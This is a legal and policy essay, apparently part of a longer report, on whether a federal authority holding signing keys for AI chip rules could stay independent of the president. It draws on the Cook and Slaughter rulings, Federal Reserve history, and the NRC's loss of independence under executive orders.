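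If the same test applied to a chip authority, a member who hid shares in a chip company would be easier to dismiss than one with a disputed mortgage, because the concealment would bear directly on her work. But the test leaves judges much discretion. The majority also declined to adopt the district judge's view that only conduct in office counts, so a president may still search a member's past for a reason to dismiss her.

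The Court decided the case on procedure. It had written in two cases, from 1901 and 1903, that an officer with a fixed term was entitled to notice and a hearing before removal, and Roberts presumed that Congress knew this when it created the Fed in 1913. A governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. She has no right to a trial or a meeting with the president. An exchange of documents may be enough, but a social media post demanding that she resign is not. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that Congress had expressly required notice and a hearing in dozens of other statutes but not in this one.

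A president could complete this minimal procedure in a few weeks, so most of the protection comes from the judge's power to keep a governor at work during the lawsuit. Roberts held that courts have this power, at least when the governor is likely to win. Otherwise a president could keep her out for years on a worthless pretext and have the government compensate her with back pay. Thomas replied that in 237 years the Court had never upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling also clarifies what judges can do for officials outside the Fed. But those officials must first show that their dismissal was probably unlawful, which few commissioners could do after *Slaughter*.

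For an authority that signs chip rules, reinstatement during the lawsuit would matter more than winning in the end. FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter was out of office for most of the 15 months her case took, while Cook has gone on voting. But 15 days passed between Trump's letter to Cook and the judge's order, far longer than a chip update needs. If a single official held the whole update key, she could lose her job on Monday and her successor could remove her from the chips' list of signers by Tuesday. The Fed's seven-member board protects it against this, since firing one governor seldom changes the majority.

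### Two old banks and a long argument about them

Trump's lawyers did not dispute that Congress could constitutionally protect Fed governors. Justice Thomas disputed this, and most of the Court's written defence of the exception is in Chief Justice Roberts's reply to him.

In 1791 the First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States. The federal government owned part of it, but the directors answered only to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton had wanted it that way because he feared people would suspect a publicly run bank of political manipulation, and that this suspicion would destroy its credit when the country most needed it. The Second Bank, chartered in 1816, had 25 directors, of whom the president appointed and could remove only five. Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension of its charter in 1832, and the country did not have another central bank until 1913, after a series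 of financial panics. Roberts concluded that the founders had kept monetary policy away from the president, and that the Fed continues the tradition.

According to Thomas, the early banks were businesses with no governmental power, and they did not officially set monetary policy or make rules for other banks. Today's Board writes regulations for commercial banks, can fine a bank $1 million a day for breaking its reporting requirements, and regularly bans people from working in banking. Thomas also writes that the Fed's architects did not think they were reviving an American tradition. Paul Warburg, the most important of them, admired Germany's Reichsbank and described the American system as defective. Roberts answers that the early banks did act as a watchdog over state banks, and that a central bank need not stay as it was in 1791.

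Thomas has the stronger case about what the early banks did. Roberts's comparison is also weakened because their independence came from private ownership. The five directors whom the president appointed to the Second Bank had no protection from him, so the bank is a poor model for a presidential appointee whom the president cannot dismiss. Roberts's argument works only if the early banks stand for a principle, which he describes as keeping monetary policy free of political interference. Relying on that principle makes the exception more flexible than a literal reading of history would allow, but it still covers only monetary policy.

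Justice Amy Coney Barrett, also dissenting, found the ruling in "serious tension" with the categorical rule in *Slaughter*. She asked whether all of the Fed's regulatory powers are related to monetary policy, whether the Court had accepted the existing ones because they were old, and whether history might justify other exceptions. She did not answer these questions because she thought the constitutional issue was not part of the case. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, also took no position on the constitutional issue. He would have issued a short ruling for the president in the autumn of 2025 on the two points the district judge had decided, and he complained that the Court had delayed the lawsuit for nine months.

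Five justices upheld the Fed's protection, one would have struck it down, and three did not say. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, whose vote the majority needed, wrote separately to stress the ruling's limits. It does not decide whether Trump may remove Cook, because that will depend largely on facts no court has yet found. Kavanaugh wanted the Fed's status settled at once because even temporary doubt might lead a president to dismiss several governors and could cause turmoil in the economy. This argument would help an old institution that markets already rely on, but a chip authority that did not yet exist could hardly claim that leaving its members unprotected would disrupt anything.

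### The second attempt to remove Cook

Roberts confirmed in a footnote that the president could try again with proper notice. On the day of the ruling, Semafor quoted Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, as saying it remained to be seen how a second attempt would fare.

Trump's new attempt to fire Lisa Cook began within weeks. In early August, ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that the White House had demanded a response from her. A presidential memorandum of 7 October then ordered a closed hearing of no more than four hours, according to *Lisa Cook faces mortgage allegations as Trump renews bid to oust her*, published on 9 October. Trump appointed a three-member "committee of inquiry" to hold it. The phrase also appears in Roberts's opinion, which mentions the committee that President Taft formed before the first for-cause dismissal by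 a president. Trump's appointees are Kevin Hassett, his chief economic aide; Andrea Lucas, who leads the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, the acting head of the Office of Government Ethics and Trump's choice for labour secretary. They will recommend whether there is cause to fire Cook, and Trump will decide.

The White House first wanted the hearing in early November and later moved it to 14 December. On 6 November both sides asked the district judge to put the lawsuit on hold, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, then told the White House that she would not take part in the hearing unless the process changed. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* reports his objections that Hassett had already made up his mind, that Cook would have to hand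 over her documents at once but would see the government's only a week before the hearing, and that nobody had told her what the committee would treat as cause. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) adds that the administration had threatened to go ahead without her and to draw adverse conclusions from her absence.

If Trump dismisses Cook again, she can return to court, and judges will have to apply the "substantial threshold" for the first time. Her refusal carries some risk, because the Court required only an opportunity to respond, and a judge might find that she had one and declined it. But a committee of the president's own officials can't easily show that he didn't simply want a more agreeable governor. Ballard Spahr notes that the administration has also asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against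 her. Until one side wins, it will be unclear how much the exception protects a governor whom a president is determined to remove.

### A Federal Reserve for chips

Suppose Congress creates a chip authority funded by an annual fee on every chip. Its seven members serve 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause. The president fires two members who refused to sign an exemption for his project, and they ask a judge to reinstate them.

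Members of an independent chip agency would need a reason to be treated like Cook rather than Slaughter. The Congressional Research Service infers from the two rulings that the Court might look for founding-era analogues when it considers other officials. The first Congresses did legislate about technology and technical standards.

One candidate is the Patent Act of 1790, which gave decisions about patents to the Secretary of State, the Secretary of War and the Attorney General. Judging whether a machine was useful and important enough to deserve protection required some technical expertise, but the president could dismiss all three officials.

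The Coinage Act of 1792 comes closer to an independent check. Once a year, officials tested a sample of new coins for their gold and silver content in front of the chief justice and four executive officers. The president could not dismiss the chief justice, and the Mint's senior officers lost their posts if the coins fell too far short of the standard. This might be a respectable precedent for a protected body that inspects what a chip authority has signed, but not for one that makes the rules, because the inspectors examined only the government's coins and gave no orders to private parties.

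Safety rules for a dangerous technology came later, half a century after the Constitution. Under an 1838 act, passed after many steamboat boilers had exploded, federal district judges appointed the inspectors, but the inspectors could only examine boilers and had no power to write national rules for them.

The dismissed members might rely on the principle behind the early banks instead. Hamilton wanted private directors because a government short of money is tempted to debase its currency, and because even the suspicion that it might do so causes damage. A president with the update key would also be tempted to misuse it for short-term gain, and companies might not build on American chips if they suspected that he could switch the chips off. The analogy is fair and would be a good argument to make to Congress. As a constitutional argument it is probably too broad, because governments are tempted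 to misuse most of their powers, including the power to investigate companies, and the Court had just given the president control of the FTC.

The majority in *Cook* consisted of Roberts, Kavanaugh and the three justices who dissented in *Slaughter*. Those three would probably uphold a protected chip authority, but they would need two more votes. Roberts and Kavanaugh both relied on the distinct history of central banking. Of the other four justices, only Barrett asked whether there might be further exceptions. The president's lawyers would also argue that chip rules affect national security and foreign policy, where his constitutional claims are strongest.

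If the authority lost its removal protection, it would keep its long terms and its fee, but these would do less to protect its independence. Roberts explained in *Cook* that, without removal protection, the length of a term sets only a maximum. A member appointed for 14 years could lose her job in the first week. The seven seats would still slow down a president who wanted to avoid the embarrassment of firing members, but not one who was willing to fire them.

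The fee would prevent Congress from cutting off the authority's funding, but a chair loyal to the president could still do so. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Fed's earnings and does not depend on annual appropriations. In February 2025 its acting director, whom Trump had just installed, told the Fed that the bureau needed no more money for the next quarter.

### Giving the key to the Fed

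The second plan uses the Federal Reserve because it already has a precedent for independence from the president. Congress would amend the Federal Reserve Act so that the governors decide on chip rules and keep the update key in one of their own buildings. To change a rule, a president would have to persuade four governors or replace them.

Roberts seems to have foreseen such plans. In a footnote he wrote that in upholding the Fed with its present powers, the Court did not suggest that Congress could give it new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The footnote leaves the question open, and Jones Day (2026), a law firm, likewise says it is unsettled how much executive power the Fed may use while its governors are protected from removal. But a cap on training runs has little to do with interest rates or the supply of money, so it would be a clear example of an attenuated power.

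The connection would be stronger for some chips than others. The Fed supervises banks, and a rule for computers that run payments or make automated trades could be part of keeping the financial system stable. Congress might give the Fed the keys to those computers without taking it far beyond its present work. But the Fed's supervision of banks is less secure than its control of interest rates. Trump's Executive Order 14215, for instance, exempts the Fed's monetary policy from White House supervision but not its regulation of banks. Keys to banks' computers also would not cover the data centres where companies train the largest models.

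A court that found the chip power too remote from monetary policy would have to choose a remedy. It could not let the president dismiss a governor from only her chip duties, because she holds one office. It might strike out the chip power, which would protect the central bank but leave no one with legal authority to sign new chip rules when the existing ones expired. Or it might follow its usual practice in these cases and strike out the governors' protection from removal, which would endanger the independence that *Cook* had just preserved. The justices in the *Cook* majority would probably prefer to strike out the chip power, but no Congress should want to risk the Fed's independence on that.

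Congress might try a more modest version in which the Fed only stores the key and signs what another body has approved. The Reserve Banks already do something like this for the Treasury, processing its payments and running its bond auctions as agents under its instructions. If a department decided on the chip rules and a Reserve Bank signed them, the president could control the rules through the department. He would find it harder to seize the key, which would be in a building with its own guards and under officials he had not appointed. The Reserve Bank could also refuse to sign a file with no lawful decision behind it, which would be a real improvement on keeping the key in a cabinet department.

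The Fed would have good reasons to refuse even this. Its staff know how to protect cryptographic keys, because the payment systems depend on them, but they have no particular knowledge of AI. If the Fed declined to renew the rules on one company's chips, that company, its customers and its senators would lobby the governors. Presidents already have a strong motive to seek control of the Fed before an election, and giving the Fed the power to switch off data centres would add another.

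### Does legal independence work?

Winning in court does little to preserve governors' independence if they give in to pressure from the president. Economists have studied central banks for decades, partly because many have strong legal protection but some of those still act as though they had none.

Carola Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, read two business-intelligence firms' regular country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 and recorded each reported case of government pressure on a bank. She found such reports for 39 per cent of the banks. Governments almost always wanted looser policy, and they also pressed banks with strong legal independence. Inflation tended to be higher where there was pressure, but this does not prove that pressure caused it, since a country with economic trouble may have more of both. The true share of banks under pressure is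 probably higher than 39 per cent, because the reports cover only what analysts noticed and would not include a quiet call that the governor obeyed.

In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, Thomas Drechsel (2024) used archives to compile more than 800 personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160, while Bill Clinton had six in eight years. A contact does not necessarily involve pressure, so Drechsel used one well-documented episode to separate political pressure from other reasons for contact. In late 1971 Nixon, who was recording his own conversations, pushed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to loosen policy before the 1972 election. Drechsel added the contacts to a statistical model of how prices, interest rates and output move together over time, and required the model to treat the burst of contacts in that period as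 mostly political pressure.

In his 2024 estimate, pressure half as strong as Nixon's, lasting six months, eventually raises US prices by more than 8 per cent, with no clear gain in output. The exact figure is uncertain because it relies heavily on a single episode. In the same months, Nixon froze wages and prices and ended the dollar's link to gold, which makes the effects of pressure hard to isolate. The history behind the figure is better established. Burns had the same removal protection as Cook, and Nixon never tried to fire him. Instead, Nixon's aides planted a false story that Burns had asked for a pay rise, and let it be known that the president was considering a plan to enlarge the Board. In the terms used for chip authorities, Nixon directed the holder without replacing him.

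Turkey is an example of what can happen when a president does replace the central bank governor. By law, the governor once had a fixed term and could be dismissed only on narrow grounds, but decrees issued in 2018, as the country moved to a presidential system, gave the president control over appointments. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019, saying he had ignored requests to cut rates. Çetinkaya's successor, Murat Uysal, cut them from 24 per cent to 8.25 per cent in under a year. Erdoğan dismissed him too, in November 2020, after the lira had lost much of its value. The next governor, Naci Ağbal, was dismissed in March 2021, two days after he raised the rate to 19 per cent.

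The president had now dismissed three governors in about 20 months. The fourth began cutting interest rates in September 2021 even though inflation was near 20 per cent, and by October 2022 official annual inflation had passed 85 per cent. Energy prices and the war in Ukraine contributed, but few countries with similar problems had inflation nearly as high. Uysal's case is perhaps the most useful for anyone designing a chip authority, because he did what the president wanted and was dismissed anyway when the policy went badly.

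The United States lies somewhere between these cases. Trump spent much of 2025 demanding that the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, cut interest rates by as much as three percentage points. In April he wrote that Powell's termination could not come fast enough. Shares and the dollar fell, and within days Trump told reporters he had no intention of firing Powell. In the summer he criticized the cost of renovating the Fed's buildings. In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas and threatened to indict him over his Senate testimony about the renovation. Powell called this a pretext and said the real reason was that the Fed had set rates on its own judgement.

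The Fed did cut rates by a total of three-quarters of a point between September and December 2025. The job market was weakening and many economists favoured cuts, so nobody can say with confidence how much the pressure contributed. The cuts were far smaller than the three points Trump wanted. He got a new chair in the ordinary way, when Powell's four-year term as chair ended in May 2026. His nominee, Kevin Warsh, now leads the Board. When reporters asked Warsh in October whether he or the Fed would take part in the hearing against Cook, he replied "not to my knowledge", according to the Los Angeles Times.

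Investors' reaction helped protect Powell in April 2025. Investors can sell bonds and dollars within minutes of a threat to the Fed, and they can react because the Fed announces each decision and publishes the votes. A president who pressured a chip authority would face no similar market reaction. Companies that rent computing power might object to a new rule that harmed them, but an exemption for a single government project would harm no customer directly, and outsiders might not know about it. Even a market reaction does not always stop a president. The lira fell after Erdoğan dismissed Çetinkaya in 2019 and Ağbal in 2021, but he did not reinstate either governor.

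## The nuclear commissions, and control without dismissal

The removal clause that the Supreme Court struck down in *Slaughter* also appears, word for word, in the laws that created two nuclear commissions. The Atomic Energy Commission took custody of the country's atomic bombs in 1947. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed civilian reactors since 1975. Four days after the ruling, National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) listed the NRC among the agencies whose members the president can now dismiss without a reason.

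Presidents have controlled both nuclear commissions mostly without dismissing their members. Harry Truman ordered the transfer of atomic weapons to the armed forces. Donald Trump has dismissed one NRC commissioner, but he also controls the agency through its chair, rules, money, staff and lawyers. Those methods would also work on a chip commission, even if its members somehow kept their protection from dismissal.

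### Custody of the bomb

After the Second World War, Congress argued over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, and it chose civilians. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a commission of five members, who served staggered five-year terms and had the same removal protection as FTC commissioners. On 1 January 1947, the commission took over the wartime laboratories, the factories and the bombs.

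On 21 July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal went to the White House with several military leaders and formally asked Truman to return the whole atomic stockpile to military custody, as CrimeReads recounts. The commissioners also attended. Truman, who dreaded using the weapons again, refused within days and said publicly that they belonged in civilian hands. In September, a National Security Council policy stated that the decision to use atomic weapons in a war was the president's.

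The commission had won the dispute only because Truman took its side. The 1946 Act let the president deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he chose, as a White House aide noted in the Kennedy years (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy*).

Truman began to use that power after the Korean War broke out in 1950. Bombs then had a removable core of fissile material and could not produce a nuclear explosion without it. That year Truman and the commission agreed to send bombs without their cores to England, Guam and a few aircraft carriers. The cores stayed in the United States, ready to follow by fast plane, so the commission still held a part that the military needed. In April 1951, according to Nuclear Secrecy, a blog on the history of the bomb, Truman authorised the transfer of a small number of complete weapons for Guam without consulting the commission.

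By September 1952 he had approved a general division of custody. The Defense Department would hold all bombs kept abroad and any it needed at home, the commission would hold the rest, and the president would retain total authority over their use. *Guarding the guardians*, a study of civilian control over nuclear weapons, places the breach in what it calls "assertive control" in these years and the change to "delegative control" in 1953–58.

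The commission therefore held the bombs and controlled the staff who guarded them, while the president had the right to decide whether to release a bomb. This arrangement stopped generals from taking a weapon on their own initiative, but nobody had designed it to restrain the president. Removal protection made no difference, because a commissioner who defied a lawful order to release a bomb would have given Truman cause to dismiss him.

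A chip statute would repeat this arrangement if it told a commission to guard the update key and sign whatever the president directed. The commission could still stop an intelligence agency or a cabinet secretary from using the key without permission, and the president would have to give an order that somebody might later find. To give the commissioners a legal reason to refuse him, Congress would have to leave out the president's power to direct a signature, although after *Slaughter* he could dismiss them for refusing.

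### The NRC under new orders

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress decided that these jobs conflicted, so it split them in the 1970s. Promotion went to what became the Department of Energy, and safety went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which the U.S. Code still describes as an "independent regulatory commission". The NRC wrote reactor rules without White House review until 2025.

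Trump ended that in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). NPR (2025) reported that by May the NRC had to send new safety rules to the White House for review and possible editing.

On 23 May Trump signed a second order aimed at the NRC alone, Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It gave the agency 18 months to finish a "wholesale revision" of its rules, working with the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation Elon Musk once led. The NRC had to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on any extension of an old reactor's licence within a year. If a review ran late, a cap would limit the hours the agency could bill to the applicant.

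The order also told the NRC to reconsider its technical assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, carries a proportionate risk, and it called the models based on that assumption flawed. A comparable order to a chip commission might name a training limit that the president considered unscientific.

Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had been chair until January. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the email arrived after 6 p.m. on a Friday and that Hanson read it the following Monday. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. The White House said that organisations work better when their leaders pursue the same goals, which is not one of the statute's three grounds for removal. Hanson called his dismissal illegal, but *Slaughter* has since made that argument very hard to win.

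Annie Caputo, a Republican who had long wanted faster licensing, announced her resignation at the end of July and gave family reasons. But Camacho's unnamed sources describe a West Wing meeting where the president's head of personnel made clear that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, was in charge, with a DOGE appointee acting for him inside the NRC. Caputo was reportedly furious. She has not commented, so her reasons remain uncertain.

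In September the two remaining Democrats told senators that they might be fired. Matthew Marzano said this was a "possibility" if he refused to license an unsafe reactor, but that he would refuse anyway, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators fear dismissal if they slow Trump nuclear power plans*. The Senate later confirmed two more Republicans, giving the president's party three of the five seats without another dismissal.

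### How independent is the NRC now?

Seth Cohen, a lawyer who joined the government through DOGE and became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, told officials in the summer of 2025 to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do," according to meeting records that the investigative outlet ProPublica obtained. He now sits on the committee that oversees the rewrite of the NRC's rules. Three serving officials told Camacho that the agency makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House, and sometimes at their direction. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under Barack Obama, says the NRC is no longer independent.

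The commissioners have been more guarded in public. All five agreed that the NRC's independence was critical when a House committee asked them in April 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee* (2026). The previous chair, David Wright, said he had pushed back when Cohen suggested that the NRC would "rubber-stamp" designs from the Energy and Defense departments. Another person familiar with that meeting told Camacho that Wright had misdescribed the proposal and that it was for simultaneous reviews.

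The commission's decisions since *Slaughter* partly support both views. In October 2026 it adopted a rule that lets companies reuse safety data from reactors the two departments have tested. After critics objected, it added a passage confirming that safety standards had not changed and that it would still do its own review (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). A November rule on licensing hearings sets strict deadlines, but the NRC dropped a proposal to restrict representation by non-lawyers, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Public comments therefore still have some effect, but neither concession departed from the policies or timetable that Trump had set.

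Another November rule narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress wrote into law in 1957. Trump had ordered the NRC to cut the committee to the statutory minimum. As The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) explains, the committee will lose its right to propose new rules and get an answer within 90 days, unless significant objections by 17 December stop the change. The president could not abolish the committee because a statute requires it, but that statute did not protect the right to an answer. A chip commission's technical advisers would be equally exposed to such cuts wherever Congress left their duties to the commission's own rules.

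None of this proves that American reactors have become less safe. Stephen Burns, another former chair, thinks the test will come when the NRC considers designs that the Energy Department or the military has already approved. If the NRC never finds a problem with any of them, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the designs were good or the reviewers were afraid to object.

### The case for presidential control

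The administration's main argument is accountability to voters, which Roberts later also argued in *Slaughter*. Executive Order 14215 applies this argument to rule-making because independent agencies had been issuing important rules without presidential review. The order also seeks "unified and coherent" execution of the law, since people don't know which interpretation to follow when an agency and a department read the same statute differently.

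Consistency would matter a lot for chips. Suppose the Commerce Department allows a sale abroad on the condition that the chips run only small jobs, and an independent commission then signs a rule that lifts the condition. Somebody has to settle the disagreement, and the president is the natural choice.

For reactors, the argument is mostly about speed. Executive Order 14300 says that 133 reactors authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, while only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. It blames the NRC for worrying about remote risks and ignoring the consequences of having too little power. Congress had similar complaints, and a law Joe Biden signed in 2024 told the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece that defends the changes at the NRC, says the agency recently approved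 construction of a new type of small reactor in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule.

Critics reply that cheap gas and scarce finance did more than the NRC to stop new plants. White House review has also caused delays. In May 2025 the commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion, which the industry wanted. The draft went to the White House in July and was still there the following February. A president can fairly claim the right to set priorities, but that does not require the review to be secret. Burns says the review has made the NRC's rule-making less transparent, because drafts now become public only after the White House has agreed to them.

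### Choosing the chair

A president can change the NRC's chair without removing anyone from the commission. Trump gave the post to David Wright in January 2025 and to Ho Nieh a year later, but Wright kept his seat and vote.

The chair of a commission usually runs its staff and decides when it votes. At a chip commission, a chair loyal to the president could keep the renewal of a rule off the agenda until the chips locked, or put a friend in charge of the signing office. Emergency powers would give the chair even more control. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a reorganisation plan let the NRC's chair act alone in a reactor emergency. Designers of a chip commission would probably want a similar power for urgent security flaws, which would let the chair use the signing key before the other commissioners had met.

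If the statute gave the choice to the president, courts could do little about it. But a commissioner or chip owner could sue if the chair skipped a vote the statute required, so the protection would depend on how specific Congress made the voting rules.

### Reviewing rules and deciding what the law means

Executive Order 14215 requires agencies to send every significant rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, before publishing it. The NRC told Camacho that if it and OIRA cannot agree, the president decides.

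If chip rules went through the same review, a president could edit a rule or block it by delaying the review. The fusion rule spent seven months in review, long enough for two successive three-month chip rules to expire. The commission could technically sign an update without OIRA's approval, and every chip would accept it, but after *Slaughter* the president could dismiss the members who had voted for it.

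A court would be unlikely to forbid the review itself. By its own terms, the order creates no enforceable rights, and presidents have reviewed departments' rules this way for decades. Courts have been firmer when Congress sets a deadline. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), a federal judge held that the White House could not use its review to delay a rule past a statutory deadline. If a chip statute required a decision on each renewal two weeks before expiry, owners could therefore sue when that deadline was missed. They could also challenge a final rule if the commission's evidence did not support what the White House had written into it.

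The order's seventh section is less familiar and might do more damage. It makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on every employee of the executive branch. Suppose the chip statute caps training runs by "any person", and the attorney general decides that a contractor on a presidential project is not a "person" under the statute. An official whose only power is to refuse to sign unlawful updates would have to treat that exemption as lawful. The president would have removed the official's grounds for refusing without dismissing the official.

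Judges do not have to accept the attorney general's reading. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means. But only someone with a concrete injury can bring a case. Democratic Party committees challenged the seventh section, fearing its effect on the Federal Election Commission, but a federal judge dismissed the case in June 2025 because they had not shown that the section had harmed them. A rival of the exempted contractor might have a better case, but it would have to know about the exemption.

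### Money

Most of the NRC's budget comes from fees on the companies it regulates, but Congress must still appropriate the money each year. The White House budget office then releases it in instalments. Executive Order 14215 directs the budget office to adjust the instalments to advance the president's priorities and, where the law allows, to bar an agency from spending on a particular activity.

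A president could use this to let a chip commission keep voting while the budget office withheld funds from the engineers who checked whether his own project complied with the cap. He could also cut off the signing office's funds, which would cause the rules to expire. The cap on billable hours in Executive Order 14300 suggests a less visible method. If a commission stopped earning fees once a review passed its deadline, a careful refusal would cost it more than a quick approval.

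The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated, but enforcing it has become difficult. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid while litigation continued, because the Act probably barred the suit by groups that expected the money. The ruling was preliminary, but if it holds, the chip commission's engineers and the companies relying on them might also be unable to sue over withheld money. Permanent fees that the commission could spend without an annual appropriation or the budget office's approval would be safer, as long as the chair was willing to spend them.

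### Staff

The NRC had 2,957 employees in July 2024 and 2,477 in June 2026, according to Government Accountability Office figures that Freedom Bunker cites. About 740 people left and only 270 joined, partly because of a government-wide hiring freeze. The agency let go of only four people, while nine in ten of those who left retired or resigned, some with a buyout.

These numbers are better for the administration than talk of a purge suggests, and the same report found that most of the people interviewed were not worried about safety. By the spring, new hires again outnumbered departures. But Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the losses included many senior executives and subject experts, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). He has also warned that the NRC is meeting its new deadlines because it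 is handling roughly one application at a time, and that it may struggle when several arrive together.

Who fills the senior posts may matter more than the total. The NRC's general counsel resigned in August 2025. A successor would normally have come from nuclear regulation, but the post went to David Taggart, an oil and gas lawyer who had just been acting general counsel at the Energy Department. The NRC's top career official left too. Executive Order 14215 also requires each independent agency to have a White House liaison, a post the administration can fill politically.

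A signing office might have only a dozen people who knew how to test an update and operate the security module. If half took a buyout, a president could offer replacements from a department he controlled. The commission would still set the rules, but the president's people would operate the module. A new general counsel could then advise those operators that a disputed vote was valid.

Courts can order an agency to reinstate someone it dismissed unlawfully, but they have no dismissal to reverse when an expert retires early because the job has become miserable. Congress could set a minimum staff for the signing office and require two operators to be present for every signature. A judge could enforce those rules, which would at least keep the office from relying on a single compliant new hire.

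### Lawsuits

Three reactor firms, including Valar Atomics, have joined a lawsuit arguing that the NRC has no authority over their small reactors and that states should regulate them instead. Lawyers following the case had expected the courts to dismiss it, ProPublica reports, but Trump's appointees pushed for a settlement, and the career lawyer handling the case left. Settlement talks were still under way in March 2026.

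Whoever controls an agency's lawyers can give away its powers without changing its rules or replacing its commissioners. A company that wanted to escape the cap on training runs could sue the chip commission, and the government could settle by promising the company an exemption. The commission would also need lawyers if somebody took its key. The Justice Department conducts most federal lawsuits, and an attorney general who had approved the seizure would be very unlikely to send lawyers to court to undo it.

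A judge might reject a settlement that broke the statute, but the parties can often end a case without asking a judge to approve the terms. Other companies or members of the public could try to join the lawsuit if they learned of it in time and had enough at stake. Congress could let the commission hire its own lawyers and sue in its own name, but its members would then have to authorise a lawsuit against the president who could dismiss them. A court might still regard the case as a dispute within the executive branch and decline to hear it.

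## Courts and Congress as holders of the keys

Presidents have been able to control the nuclear commissions through money, staff and lawyers because those commissions belong to the executive branch. Federal judges are outside that branch. They hold office for life, Congress can remove them only by impeachment, and the Constitution forbids cutting their pay. Congress also has its own agencies, such as the Library of Congress and the Government Accountability Office.

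In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court left some room for offices like these by not deciding whether the president must control functions that bodies outside the executive branch have traditionally handled. A summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, gives legislative-branch agencies as an example. But the Court treated making and enforcing rules for private companies as executive power, and that work stays executive wherever Congress assigns it. Older cases also limit what Congress may give to judges or keep for itself. A court or a congressional agency could therefore probably hold only part of update authority.

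### Could judges write the rules?

In 1984 Congress created the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines on how long judges should imprison people convicted of federal crimes. The statute placed it in the judicial branch and gave it seven voting members, at least three of them federal judges. The president appointed all seven with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for good cause. John Mistretta, who had received an 18-month sentence for a cocaine offence, argued that Congress had given away its lawmaking power and drawn judges into politics. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989) the Supreme Court rejected both arguments, eight to one.

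The reasoning in *Mistretta* offers weak support for giving chip rules to a protected body in the judicial branch. Justice Harry Blackmun relied on sentencing already being judges' work, and he compared the guidelines to the rules of procedure that courts write for themselves. He added that the guidelines did not regulate the public's conduct. A cap on training runs would limit what companies may do with their own machines, which judges have not traditionally decided. A year earlier, in *Morrison v. Olson*, the Court had also repeated that Congress generally may not give life-tenured judges executive or administrative duties.

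The Sentencing Commission is in the judicial branch, but it still depends on the president and the Senate to fill its seats. It had no quorum from early 2019 until August 2022 because they had left seats empty. A chip commission with three-month rules could not have functioned without a quorum for that long.

Blackmun also warned the political branches against using judges' reputation for impartiality to make their own work look neutral. If judges set a cap that half the country disliked, people might trust them less in ordinary cases too.

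### Could a court keep the key?

A more modest plan would leave the rules to a department and have a court store the signing module. Courts already hold disputed money, sealed documents and evidence. Froomkin thought it was a close question whether judges could constitutionally hold the Clipper keys, and no court has decided the question for any similar key.

The president could still control the rules through the department, as with a Reserve Bank that only stored the key. Custody would mainly stop officials from using the key without a lawful decision. The court would also need better guards than most courts have. The US Marshals Service, which protects federal courthouses, is part of the Justice Department. Marshals have a legal duty to obey court orders, but if the president sent officers to seize the module, both the officers and the marshals would answer to him. The judiciary's computers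 are not especially safe either. In August 2025, the judiciary acknowledged sophisticated attacks on its electronic filing system and said it was tightening access to sensitive documents.

Judges could instead choose the person who keeps the key. The Constitution lets Congress give "the Courts of Law" the power to appoint inferior officers. In *Morrison*, the removal-protection case, a panel of three judges had appointed the prosecutor. The Supreme Court approved the appointment because she had one limited task and the executive branch had a conflict of interest in investigating its own senior officials. The judges who chose her could not supervise her or hear cases about her work.

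A signer whose only discretion was to refuse files not backed by a lawful decision would have a similar claim, because he too would be checking the executive. But his job would be permanent and would affect every chip in the scheme, so a court might decide he was too important to count as an inferior officer.

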